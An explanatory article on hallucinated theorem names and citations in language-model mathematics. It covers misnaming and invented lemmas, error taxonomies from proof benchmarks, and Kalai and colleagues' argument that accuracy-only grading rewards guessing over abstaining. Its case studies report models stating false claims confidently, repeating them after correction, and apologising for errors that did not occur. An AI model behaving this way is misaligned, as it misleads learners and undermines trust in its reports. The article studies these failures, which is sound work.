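# Fabricated and misattributed theorems in language model output

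## What a theorem's name tells the reader

A theorem is a mathematical statement with a proof, which is a series of logical steps that derives it from definitions and earlier results. A lemma is a theorem that a mathematician proves as a step toward a larger result. Mathematicians rely heavily on results that others have proved. To refer to one, a writer may give a citation to the paper or book that contains the proof, or may use a conventional name, such as the Pythagorean theorem. A result with a conventional name is called a named theorem.

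Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, based on very large collections of writing. Those collections contain many theorem names and citations, so the models produce them too, sometimes incorrectly. For example, a true statement may carry the name of a different theorem, or a cited paper may not exist. Plausible but false output is usually called hallucination. The next section classifies these errors.

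### A wrong name in a right answer

*ChatGPT may excel in States Medical Licensing Examination but falters in basic Linear Algebra* (Bagno, Dana-Picard and Reches, June 2023) contains a very small example. The three, who teach at the Jerusalem College of Technology, wanted to know whether ChatGPT could stand in for a teacher. Among other things, they asked it whether the row space and the column space of a matrix have the same dimension. Its answer was informative and well reasoned, and it correctly added that the row space of a matrix is the column space of its transpose. But it wrongly called this additional fact the fundamental theorem of linear algebra.

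The three commented only, "This is clearly not true." When they put the same question to GPT-4, the newer model at the time, it did not repeat the wrong name. It instead added, correctly, that the two spaces coincide when the matrix is square and has full rank.

The mathematics was correct, but the theorem had the wrong name. A little linear algebra with a two-row matrix is enough to show why.

### The claim, worked through

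Let A be the matrix with rows (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6), so its columns are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). The row space is the set of all sums of multiples of the rows. The second row is twice the first, so the row space is just the multiples of (1, 2, 3), which form a line in three-dimensional space. The column space is the set of all sums of multiples of the columns. All three columns are multiples of (1, 2), so the column space is a line in the plane. The dimension of such a space is the smallest number of vectors that generate it, which is 1 for both.

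The transpose of A has the rows of A as its columns, which are (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6). Its column space is all the combinations of these two vectors, so it equals the row space of A, and no computation is needed to show this. If this fact is a theorem at all, its proof is one line long. Armstrong (2022), in *Notes for Homework 3*, a set of university course notes, uses it as the definition of the row space.

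The three had asked about the equality of the two dimensions, which is a different kind of fact. In the example, the row space contains vectors with three entries and the column space contains vectors with two, so the spaces have no vectors in common and cannot be compared directly. It is not obvious why a matrix with 50 rows and 80 columns should have exactly as many independent rows as independent columns.

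Here is one argument. Suppose the column space has dimension r. Pick r vectors that generate it and make them the columns of a matrix C. Every column of A is a combination of those r vectors, and this means that A is a product CR, where R has r rows. Now read the same product by rows: every row of A is a combination of the r rows of R. The row space therefore has dimension at most r. Running the argument again on the transpose gives the opposite inequality, and the two dimensions are equal. (For the example, C is the single column (1, 2) and R is the single row (1, 2, 3).)

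That proof is short, but it still needs an idea. Armstrong prefers a proof by row and column operations, which takes about five pages, and warns students that it is harder than they might expect. nLab, a wiki for mathematicians, calls the equality "somewhat nontrivial". What to define and what to prove is partly a matter of taste, though. nLab also notes that some authors define the rank of a matrix by the factorization above, and the equality then follows immediately.

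The remaining two spaces are the null spaces of A and its transpose. The null space of A is the set of vectors x for which Ax = 0. Both rows of A give the same equation, x + 2y + 3z = 0, whose solutions form the plane through the origin spanned by (−2, 1, 0) and (−3, 0, 1). The null space of the transpose is called the "left null space" of A.

| Subspace | Lies in | For the matrix A | Dimension |
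|---|---|---|---|
| Row space | three-dimensional space | multiples of (1, 2, 3) | 1 |
| Null space | three-dimensional space | solutions of x + 2y + 3z = 0 | 2 |
| Column space | the plane | multiples of (1, 2) | 1 |
| Left null space | the plane | multiples of (2, −1) | 1 |

The dimensions of the row space and the null space add up to 3, the number of columns. The other two add up to 2, the number of rows. The spaces in each pair are also perpendicular. Multiplying (1, 2, 3) entry by entry with (−2, 1, 0) and adding the results gives −2 + 2 + 0 = 0. Doing the same with (−3, 0, 1) gives −3 + 0 + 3 = 0. This works for any matrix A, because Ax = 0 means that every row of A has a zero product of this kind with x.

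### What mathematicians use the name for

These relations among four subspaces are the usual content of the fundamental theorem of linear algebra. Gilbert Strang, an MIT mathematician and textbook author, did much to popularize the name. Strang (1993), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Linear Algebra*, gave the theorem "as many as four parts". Part 1 is about the dimensions and Part 2 about the perpendicularity. Parts 3 and 4 give bases of perpendicular unit vectors for the four spaces that make the matrix diagonal. A sends the unit vector in the direction of (1, 2, 3) to √70 times the unit vector in the direction of (1, 2), and sends everything perpendicular to (1, 2, 3) to zero. Strang's article states the identity between the row space and the column space of the transpose in a single sentence before the theorem begins.

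Strang complained that presentations often stop at Part 1, and teachers do include different results under the theorem's name. George Washington University's *Module 8* states it in six parts, four about dimensions and two about perpendicularity. *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) uses the name for the dimension count and the perpendicularity together, and states the equality of row and column rank as a separate theorem. Armstrong, "following Gilbert Strang", gives the name to the equality of ranks alone. But *Six Great Theorems of Linear Algebra*, a one-page sheet from Strang's own department at MIT, calls that equality the "Rank Theorem". It uses "Fundamental Theorem" only for the statement that the row space and the null space are orthogonal complements, meaning that each consists of all vectors perpendicular to the other.

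A third candidate is the rank–nullity theorem, which states that the rank of a matrix plus the dimension of its null space equals the number of columns. Knill's 2023 Harvard handout *Dimension* reports that people sometimes call this the fundamental theorem, and uses "Fredholm alternative" for the perpendicularity. Rank–nullity also comes first in Georgia Tech's *The Fundamental Theorem of Linear Algebra*, and nLab calls it the fundamental theorem while noting that some authors include more.

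For the matrix A, "the fundamental theorem" can mean that 1 = 1 (Armstrong), that 1 + 2 = 3 (Knill), or that a certain line is perpendicular to a certain plane (the MIT sheet). The editors on Wikipedia's *Talk:Fundamental theorem of linear algebra* concluded in 2020 that the name was not widely established. One had expected it to mean that every vector space has a basis. Another had found 715 hits for the name on Google Scholar, against more than 1.7 million for the fundamental theorem of algebra. Search counts are crude, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

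The variety of meanings doesn't make ChatGPT's answer correct. All these authors use the name for some relation between dimensions or between perpendicular subspaces, and none of them uses it for the identity about transposes, so the verdict of Bagno and colleagues stands. The answer is still a near miss, because Armstrong uses the name for the fact they had asked about. ChatGPT gave both the right name and the right theorem, but attached the name to an adjacent sentence.

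### What a writer promises with a label

Suppose a textbook has the line "by the rank–nullity theorem, the null space of A has dimension 2". The author has left out a proof and put a name in its place. A reader who accepts the line is taking a good deal on trust:

- that a result exists which mathematicians know by this name;
- that its statement, meaning its content as distinct from what people call it, is the one the argument needs (here, that 3 − 1 = 2);
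- that it has the conditions the author supposes, conditions being the assumptions under which a theorem holds, and that the case at hand meets them;
- that somebody has proved it;
- that anyone in doubt can look it up under that name and settle the matter.

A person's name in the label is a weaker guide, because some theorems are named after someone who did not discover them, as a later section describes.

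Some of these promises can fail while others hold. In the row space episode, a theorem with that name exists, and the sentence about transposes is true and easy to prove. But the name doesn't refer to that sentence, so readers can't use it to look the sentence up. A student who searches for the fundamental theorem of linear algebra will find dimension counts and perpendicular subspaces, and may well conclude that the confusion is their own. Honest textbooks can cause similar trouble. A reader who meets the bare phrase "by the fundamental theorem of linear algebra" has to guess which of the versions above the writer meant, which is a reason to give the statement along with the name.

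Conditions are easier to overlook. Rank–nullity requires that the space on which the map acts have finite dimension. It implies that if a linear map from such a space to itself never sends two vectors to the same place, it reaches every vector. This can fail when the dimension is infinite. For example, the map that shifts each infinite sequence of numbers one step to the right, with a zero in front, never sends two sequences to the same place, but it also never reaches a sequence that starts with 1. A writer who cites rank–nullity here reaches a false conclusion even with the right name and formula.

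Bagno and colleagues found that ChatGPT added a condition to a method that does not have one. They gave it three equations in three unknowns whose only solution is zero, and it answered that there were infinitely many solutions. They then asked for a solution by Gaussian elimination, the standard method of subtracting multiples of one equation from another. The new response stated that it would use this method but instead repeated the improvised approach of the first, this time with the correct result. When they asked how both results could hold, ChatGPT replied that Gaussian elimination assumes a "linearly independent" system and is otherwise incomplete. They called this "entirely wrong", as the method works on every system of linear equations. When they pointed this out, ChatGPT apologized and then repeated the same claim.

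ChatGPT also produced a detailed argument for a false claim, that a set of four polynomials forms a basis for the space of polynomials of degree at most 4. It had already correctly stated that the space of polynomials of degree at most n has dimension n + 1, which means that any basis for this space must have five members. The argument included systems of equations and references to definitions and proofs, and ChatGPT retracted it only after a series of leading questions.

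The paper records conversations, mostly one or a few per question, so it doesn't give an error rate. GPT-4's correct answer about the fundamental theorem is also not good evidence that the fault had gone, because its answers could change when a question was repeated. When GPT-4 was asked more than once whether every invertible matrix has linearly independent rows (it does), it first answered correctly and later vaguely. In its last answer, it apologized for an "error" that had not occurred and denied the true statement, using a miscalculated example as support.

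*ChatGPT in Linear Algebra* (Bagno, Dana-Picard and Reches, 2024), a follow-up published about nine months later, reports that many of the old mistakes had disappeared, including several about systems of equations and subspaces. But ChatGPT made a new mistake about row and column spaces, saying that they generally differ "unless the matrix is square and orthogonal". An orthogonal matrix is one whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors. The two spaces do coincide for such a matrix, but the condition is much too narrow. They also coincide for any invertible square matrix and for any symmetric one, such as the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), which is not invertible. When the researchers asked why orthogonality was necessary, ChatGPT withdrew the whole claim, including the part that was true.

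The same paper has a case in which every promise on the list holds and the answer is still wrong. Asked for a linear map from the plane to three-dimensional space that never sends two points to the same place, ChatGPT replied that there is none and cited the rank–nullity theorem by its correct name and with its correct formula. But the formula allows such a map, for example the one that sends (x, y) to (x, y, 0). ChatGPT even conceded that the null space could be zero before it drew the opposite conclusion. Looking up the theorem would not have exposed the mistake, which was in the step from the theorem to the conclusion.

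Language models have become far better at mathematics since these conversations. At the time, the three declined to endorse ChatGPT as an instructor because its answers could look flawless to an inexperienced student while containing contradictions. They thought it could be invaluable to experts, who could spot the contradictions.

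## The kinds of error

A reader can check the claims implied by a theorem's label one at a time. It helps to write out the full statement first, without the label. The reader can then classify most of the errors by asking six questions in order.

1. Does the result exist? If nobody has stated or proved it, it is an invented result. Welleck, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *NaturalProver*, give the example of a proof that takes the irrationality of the cube root of 2 from "Power of Number are Irrational". The cube root of 2 is irrational, but there is no such theorem.
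2. Is it stated correctly? If not, it is a misstated theorem. For example, with "rows" in place of "columns", the rank–nullity theorem would give 1 + 2 = 2 for the two-row matrix A from earlier.
3. Is this its name? If a real result carries the name of a different one, the error is misnaming. ChatGPT made this mistake when it called the fact about transposes the fundamental theorem of linear algebra.
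4. Do its conditions hold here? If not, it is a misapplied theorem. For example, the theorems that let a mathematician swap a limit and an integral have conditions, such as uniform convergence (roughly, convergence at the same pace everywhere). Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, list swapping the two without proving this as a typical error. To see the swap fail, take the function that equals n between 0 and 1/n and is zero elsewhere. Its integral is 1 for every n. But at any fixed point the values eventually become 0, so the limit function has integral 0.
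5. Does the credit go to the right person? If not, it is a misattribution. Gabriel Cramer published his rule for solving linear equations in 1750, so a response that credited it to Carl Friedrich Gauss, born in 1777, would be wrong.
6. Does the cited source exist, and does it contain the result? A source that does not exist is a fabricated reference. If the source is real but lacks the result, the error is again a misattribution, this time to a paper. An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, found both in proofs by strong models, including web addresses that lead nowhere.

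If a cited result does not exist, there is nothing further to check, since it cannot have a correct name. A citation of a real result can contain several errors at once. Even a fully correct citation may not lead to a correct argument, as when ChatGPT cited the rank–nullity theorem correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion.

An error sometimes fits both the second and third questions. For example, one could say that ChatGPT misnamed the fact about transposes, or that it misstated the fundamental theorem. A workable rule is to count the name as wrong if the statement is a true and known fact, and the statement as wrong if it is false but recognizably close to the named theorem. A made-up name on a real result is closest to misnaming, because the result is still real without the name.

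### Which errors break a proof

A theorem's name is not part of a proof's logic, so a citation error affects the proof only if the full statement, substituted for the name, is false or does not apply. Misnaming alone does not affect the proof. For example, "by the fundamental theorem of linear algebra, the row space of A is the column space of its transpose" is still true without its opening phrase and needs no further support. Crediting Cramer's rule to Gauss is also harmless to the proof, but it can make the rule harder for a reader to look up.

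An invented lemma is more dangerous. Welleck and colleagues print a proof by a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that they had trained on mathematical proofs. The model had to show that a set with a single point is never "dense-in-itself". A set is dense-in-itself if every point in it has other points of the set arbitrarily close to it. The model cited "Clopen Points in Topological Space" for the claim that a single point always forms an open set. There is no such theorem, and the claim is false on the number line, where every open set around a point contains other points. The next step relied on a second invented theorem.

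Yet the conclusion was true, because x is the only point in the set and is therefore isolated. The researchers' own system, NaturalProver, gave this argument and supported it with a real theorem. So an invented lemma can invalidate a proof without making its conclusion false, which is one reason a reader who already believes the conclusion may miss the error. If the lemma is true, someone can still repair the proof by proving it.

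The damage from a fabricated reference depends on what it supports. If the result is in standard textbooks, another citation can replace it. If the nonexistent paper was the only support for a difficult lemma, the proof is incomplete.

Some researchers grade errors by severity directly. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, have a model check a proof piece by piece and sort the faults by the work needed to fix them:

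- A genuine gap needs a substantial new argument.
- An acceptable elision leaves out something correct that an expert would find obvious or routine.
- A local repair replaces a wrong justification for a step that is correct or nearly so. One of their examples is "citing the right lemma", so misnaming belongs here.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, asked mathematicians to separate fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones. Their examples of fatal errors include an invalid application of a theorem. But they count a proof as fully correct only if it has no errors of either sort, so a valid proof with a wrong label could be counted as incorrect. Something like this may have happened to at least one of the 94 failed proofs by GPT-5.5, the best prover in their test. They classified one as a "citation error", which they define as citing the wrong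 step or lemma for an otherwise correct statement.

### Claims with no label at all

Sometimes a proof depends on an unsupported premise, a claim with no name or source that is introduced by a phrase such as "it is well known that" or "by a standard argument". Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, call this "premise smuggling" and list it alongside fabricated citations, silently altered problems and local steps that nobody has shown to fit together. An unsupported premise is related to an invented result, but it is harder to check because the reader has no source to look up and has to judge the mathematics.

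Kong and colleagues give an example from linear algebra. An invariant subspace is one that a linear map sends into itself, and an eigenspace consists of the vectors that the map multiplies by one particular number. A model assumed, without proof, that an invariant subspace always splits into its intersections with the eigenspaces. This is true if the eigenvectors span the whole space, but it fails for the map that sends (x, y) to (y, 0). The whole plane is invariant, but all the eigenvectors lie on a single line.

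Mathematicians often leave out routine steps, so a missing citation is not an error in itself. The error scheme in *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) has a category for "uncited nonstandard results", which sensibly excludes standard ones. A proof may use the Pythagorean theorem without a reference, but it must cite a lemma that a specialist would have to look up.

In the sample from GPT-5.5, Kong and colleagues attributed 13 of the 94 failures to unjustified leaps, 10 to assumptions absent from the problem, and only two to misapplied theorems. These are small numbers from one model, and Kong and colleagues put each failed proof in a single category, but the results suggest that checking only named theorems would miss many errors.

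### Aliases, shared names and bad history

Many results have more than one correct name. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, is also named after Viktor Bunyakovsky, especially in Russian textbooks. Another example is the theorem that a system of linear equations has a solution exactly when adding the right-hand sides to the coefficient matrix as an extra column does not raise its rank. English and Italian speakers call this the Rouché–Capelli theorem. It is the Kronecker–Capelli theorem in Russia and Poland, the Rouché–Fontené theorem in France, and the Rouché–Frobenius theorem in Spain and much of Latin America.

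A fair grader should accept all of these, even if the name is unusual in the language of the question. *TREAT* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) tests whether models can name a theorem from a disguised version of its formula, and it stores aliases for each of its 737 theorems. Its grader ignores capitals, punctuation and possessives, and it accepts selected synonyms and small changes in the order of surnames. "Schwarz–Cauchy" should therefore pass, but a national variant could count as wrong if it is missing from the list of aliases.

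The opposite problem occurs when several results share one name. In Czechia, "Frobenius theorem" can mean the theorem about linear systems. Elsewhere it may refer to a theorem in differential geometry, one about division algebras, or one that counts solutions of an equation in a group. A grader should judge such an answer by the statement given with the name. An answer without a statement is ambiguous, which is a lesser fault than being wrong. Textbooks also use several versions of the fundamental theorem of linear algebra, and a grader should accept any of them if it is clear which one the answer refers to.

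Some conventional names are historically inaccurate. The Kronecker product, an operation on matrices, is named after Leopold Kronecker, although there is little evidence that he was the first to define it. Johann Georg Zehfuss described it in 1858. A response that uses the usual name is still correct, because names are conventions. A response that also credits Kronecker with discovering the operation makes a separate historical claim, which the grader should mark under the fifth question.

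Some true statements, such as the fact about transposes, have no name, and the best answer to "what is this theorem called?" would have been to say so. Mazdarani and Toxtli count declining to give a name, called abstention, separately from giving a wrong one. They note that a wrong name can send a proof search toward the wrong theorem, whereas abstention is safer but less useful. Every item in their main test has a name, so abstention counts as a miss, and a grader who uses only such items will reward guessing. They also prepared 960 invalid or altered statements for which abstention is the right answer.

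Finally, a theorem that the grader does not recognize may still be real. Guo and colleagues compared the verdicts of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on proofs with those of people, and found that it could reject a proof for correctly using an unfamiliar theorem, on the ground that the argument did not start from first principles. A similar ambiguity arises with Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. *MA-ProofBench* (2026) describes two errors that lead to the same kind of "unknown identifier" message. The model may have made up a theorem name, or it may have used the short name of a real theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main library, without opening the part of the library where that name works. A grader has to search the library to tell which error has occurred.

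### What published schemes leave out

NaturalProver's categories date from May 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Welleck and colleagues had their models write proofs that cite entries by title from ProofWiki, an online collection of definitions and proofs. Fifteen mathematics students at the University of Washington judged the proofs step by step, using four categories of reference error.

| Category | Meaning | Example | Share of steps, GPT-3 | Share of steps, best NaturalProver version |
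|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid deployment | The content does not match the cited entry | "x is even, so x = 2k + 1" | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| Invalid justification | The cited entry does not support the step | The commutativity of addition, cited for xy = yx | 18.0% | 10.3% |
| Hallucinated reference | The cited entry does not exist | "Power of Number are Irrational" | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Self loop | The proof cites the theorem it is proving | Pythagoras's theorem, cited in its own proof | 2.2% | 0.9% |

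These rates are out of date, since both systems were built on a version of GPT-3 far weaker than current models. The students' agreement on the labels was also only fair (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the categories are still useful. Invalid deployment corresponds to a misstated theorem, and a hallucinated reference corresponds to an invented result.

The invalid justification category covers both misnamed and misapplied theorems. The example is a case of misnaming, because xy = yx is true for real numbers and only the label is wrong. A real theorem used where its conditions fail would fall in the same category, although that error can break the proof. We therefore cannot tell from the 18% how many steps were unsound. The scheme also has no category for misattribution to a person or for a fabricated paper, because the only sources were ProofWiki entries.

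Later schemes for classifying errors in proofs concentrate on reasoning. Guo and colleagues list ten failure modes. "Hidden assumption" covers misapplied theorems and "vague argument" covers many unsupported premises, but no category is specifically for invented results, misnamed results or wrong sources. Kong and colleagues also list ten types, including misapplied theorems, which they define to include cases where the author did not verify a theorem's conditions. If the conditions do hold, the theorem applies and the written proof only omits the check. Their "citation error" concerns references to steps and lemmas inside the proof, so it does not cover citing a nonexistent paper.

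Papers also use the word "hallucination" for different errors. In *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* it covers inserted assumptions, ignored constraints and work on a narrower problem. In *MA-ProofBench* it includes real theorems whose names Lean could not find. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, apply it to details such as invented page numbers in answers about scientific papers. Hallucination rates from these three sources would measure different things, so comparing them would require first checking what each one counts.

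## Why models produce wrong names with confidence

When a language model reaches the point in a sentence where a theorem's name belongs, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation and outputs one of them. Suppose one name gets 40%, another gets 35%, and many others share the rest. The reader sees only the chosen name, in a phrase such as "by the rank–nullity theorem", and can't tell whether it was nearly certain or only the best of several weak candidates. Models learn such phrases from textbooks, which rarely hedge a theorem's name. This probably explains much of the assured tone, but not why the probabilities are wrong or why the model gives a name instead of abstaining.

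In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) address both questions. In May 2025 they asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which he finished at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. Each model gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year (2002, 2005 and 2007), and two also named the wrong university. A revised version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports similar behavior in newer models. When asked what "PGGB" stands for, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong answer.

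### Errors that perfect training data would leave

Their first argument is about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to match the statistics of a large body of text. They assume that this text contains no errors and show that the model will still make some. They compare two tasks, generating a valid text and judging whether a given text is valid. A model that generates well can also be used to judge validity, so if judging is hard, the model must make errors when it generates text.

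For the exact version, let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but wrong ones, with |V| and |E| members. The model's error rate, e, is the probability that it outputs a member of E. To use the model as a judge, accept a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and reject it otherwise. Test this judge on a mixture in which half the texts come from the training distribution and half come evenly from E, and let m be the share that it misjudges. Kalai and colleagues prove that

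e ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the absolute difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts the judge accepts and the total probability of those same texts in the training distribution.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting a wrong text. Each such text has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's output but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to e as to m. The second is rejecting a valid text. If δ is small, the model gives the rejected texts about the same total probability as the training distribution does. Each valid text among them has a probability of at most 1/|E| in the model's output, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, and the rest goes to errors.

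The bound can be very close to the true error rate. Suppose one true statement has 101 candidate names, of which one is right. A model that has learned nothing about them gives each name a probability of 1/101. This is just below the cutoff of 1/100, so the judge rejects every name, including the right one. The right name makes up half the test, so m = 1/2. The judge accepts nothing, so δ = 0, and the bound gives e ≥ 1 − 1/100 = 0.99. The true error rate is 100/101, or about 0.9901.

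If "I don't know" also counts as a valid answer, a model that always gives it never errs, even when the training text always gives the name. The judge still rejects the right name, but δ is now 1, because all of the model's probability is on an answer that never occurs in the training text. The bound falls to 1 − 2/100 − 1 = −0.02, which rules out no error rate. So a model can avoid errors by being badly calibrated. Pretraining discourages this, because whenever δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of the accepted texts up or down by a common factor would improve the model's fit to its training text.

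Judging is hardest when there is no pattern to learn. Kalai and colleagues define arbitrary facts as ones where each question has a single right answer, chosen at random from the possible answers and independently of every other question. Birthdays are their standard example. Let N be the number of training examples, and let s be the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. Let K be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), which also replaces |E| in the cutoff behind δ. With a probability of at least 99%,

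e ≥ s − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms matter when the number of examples, N, is small. With δ = 0, the bound is 19.3% for ten billion examples but only 7.7% for a million.

Facts seen only once matter because they indicate how many facts the model has not seen. Alan Turing used the same estimate. If 20% of the observations in a sample are of things that turned up only once, the next observation has a roughly 20% chance of being something new. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate close to the bound, so the bound can't be much improved.

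Later work mostly supports the relationship, at least in controlled settings. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), Miao and Kearns varied the share of novel facts in simulated training sets, and hallucination rose and fell as the theory predicts. They also deliberately weakened calibration by giving some training examples extra weight, which cut hallucinations by up to 40%, according to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026). But the same paper finds that differentially private training, which protects individual records, miscalibrates models in a way that increases hallucination.

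*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier form of the bound, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of possible statements outside it.

### How arbitrary is a theorem's name?

Kalai and Vempala contrasted arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only by observing them, with systematic facts, which follow from rules. A theorem's statement is systematic in this sense, because anyone who can prove it can check it, but its name is mostly arbitrary. Nobody could work out from the algebra, for example, that the theorem known as Rouché–Capelli in Italy is known as Kronecker–Capelli in Russia. Reasoning therefore helps much more with the mathematics than with the name, which may be why a model can get the mathematics right and the name wrong in the same sentence.

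Still, theorem names don't fit the definition very well. Some, such as "rank–nullity", describe the theorem's content. A given surname is more plausible for some fields and centuries than for others, so the right name is not a random pick from all the candidates. Some theorems also have several right names, while the definition allows only one.

The larger problem is that the bound depends on facts that appear once, and the names of famous theorems appear thousands of times. For these names, s is close to zero, so the bound gives no information, just as it gives none for the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. It therefore can't explain ChatGPT's mistake about the fundamental theorem of linear algebra, a name with hundreds of hits on Google Scholar. The bound applies much better to a lemma that one paper names and hardly anyone cites.

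Kalai and colleagues discuss references as a similar case in the 2026 version. References have been a prominent source of hallucinations, which is surprising because authors publicize their papers, so most references appear in several places, such as journals, personal web pages and lists of publications. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how the model represents the information, since a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles.

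They call this kind of cause a "poor model" and illustrate it with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" the same way. If the choices are "her mind" and "his mind", and both sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

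Something similar could happen with theorems. If a model's internal representation barely separates two results that textbooks discuss side by side, the model will sometimes swap their names. This would fit the linear algebra episode, because the fact about transposes appears just before the fundamental theorem in Strang's article, and presumably in many lecture notes. This explanation is a conjecture, because nobody examined ChatGPT's internal representations when it made the mistake.

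The first cause could still apply when a theorem's wording varies. Kalai and colleagues assume that each fact can be written only one way, and expect more errors when there are several. A theorem can be written in many notations, and a model's training text may contain the usual form thousands of times but never a particular rewriting. This is relevant to the misnaming rates TREAT measured on disguised formulas, reported in the next section. Real training text also contains mistakes, including historical ones about who proved what, and models can copy them.

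### Why guessing pays

All of this concerns pretraining. Developers then train models further, often specifically to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucination is inevitable, since a program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and answered "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. They argue that the errors persist because of how developers and researchers grade models.

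Suppose that a right answer scores 1, abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1−t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability p can expect a score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

if it answers. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold. Here are the results for a model that is 60% sure of a theorem's name:

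| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | abstain |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but this is a slip, as its own formula gives 3.)

The first row describes ordinary grading, where wrong answers lose no points. Under this rule, a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade responses from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a fair response that contains hallucinations.

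Penalizing errors can reverse the ranking of two models. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if one point is deducted for each error, it scores −56.2 per 100 questions, against −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. When the instructions stated that errors would not be penalized, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above that of o4-mini, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. Its abstentions had therefore prevented many errors while losing only a few correct answers.

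Mathematics benchmarks have a further weakness with theorem names. Two of the ten, Omni-MATH and the hardest part of MATH, compare the model's answer with a reference answer, so a solution that cites the wrong theorem but reaches the right number gets full marks. The name has no effect on the score, whether the model guesses it or leaves it out.

The weak point in this argument is the claim that benchmarks shape how models behave. Developers plausibly choose data and methods that raise their scores, but Kalai and colleagues argue for this without measuring it. They do show that grading can discourage a remedy for errors. They had four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four, but also lowered their accuracy, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%. When the questions stated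 the scoring rule, the same remedy improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers.

They propose stating the rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it. Experiments on whether models do so have been discouraging. The four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the remedy they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had never answered. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models with penalties from 1 to 100 on questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. At a penalty of 100, answering improves the expected score only when a model is more than 99% confident. A model might well be that sure of some school problems, but the models almost never abstained at any penalty, and their rate of wrong answers hardly changed.

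Most of the evidence suggests that models have a usable sense of their own uncertainty, but they seem to abstain at a different cutoff from the one in their instructions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was stable as the penalties for wrong answers rose, yet they kept answering, and their average scores on two hard benchmarks became negative. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports from experiments with multiple-choice questions that internal confidence influences whether a model abstains. A model's cutoff can also be too high. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items at a threshold of only 10%.

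This fits the view that training rewards models for answering, and that a sentence in the prompt is not enough to undo the habit. *Honesty over Accuracy* draws that conclusion and recommends putting the penalty into training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trains one of its models this way, using the same rule on a different scale, but cautions that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that it knows its true chance of success. Even a well-trained model could be 90% sure of a wrong theorem name.

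### The pull of famous names

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, a study by Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), gives some indication of which names models choose when they guess. The researchers wanted to estimate how many theorems models know, including ones that rarely appear in their output. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for a list of 20 theorem names, with instructions to aim for variety and include rare or less commonly known theorems. They then checked each name against Wikipedia, ProofWiki and MathSciNet, a database of mathematical publications, and merged variants such as "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem".

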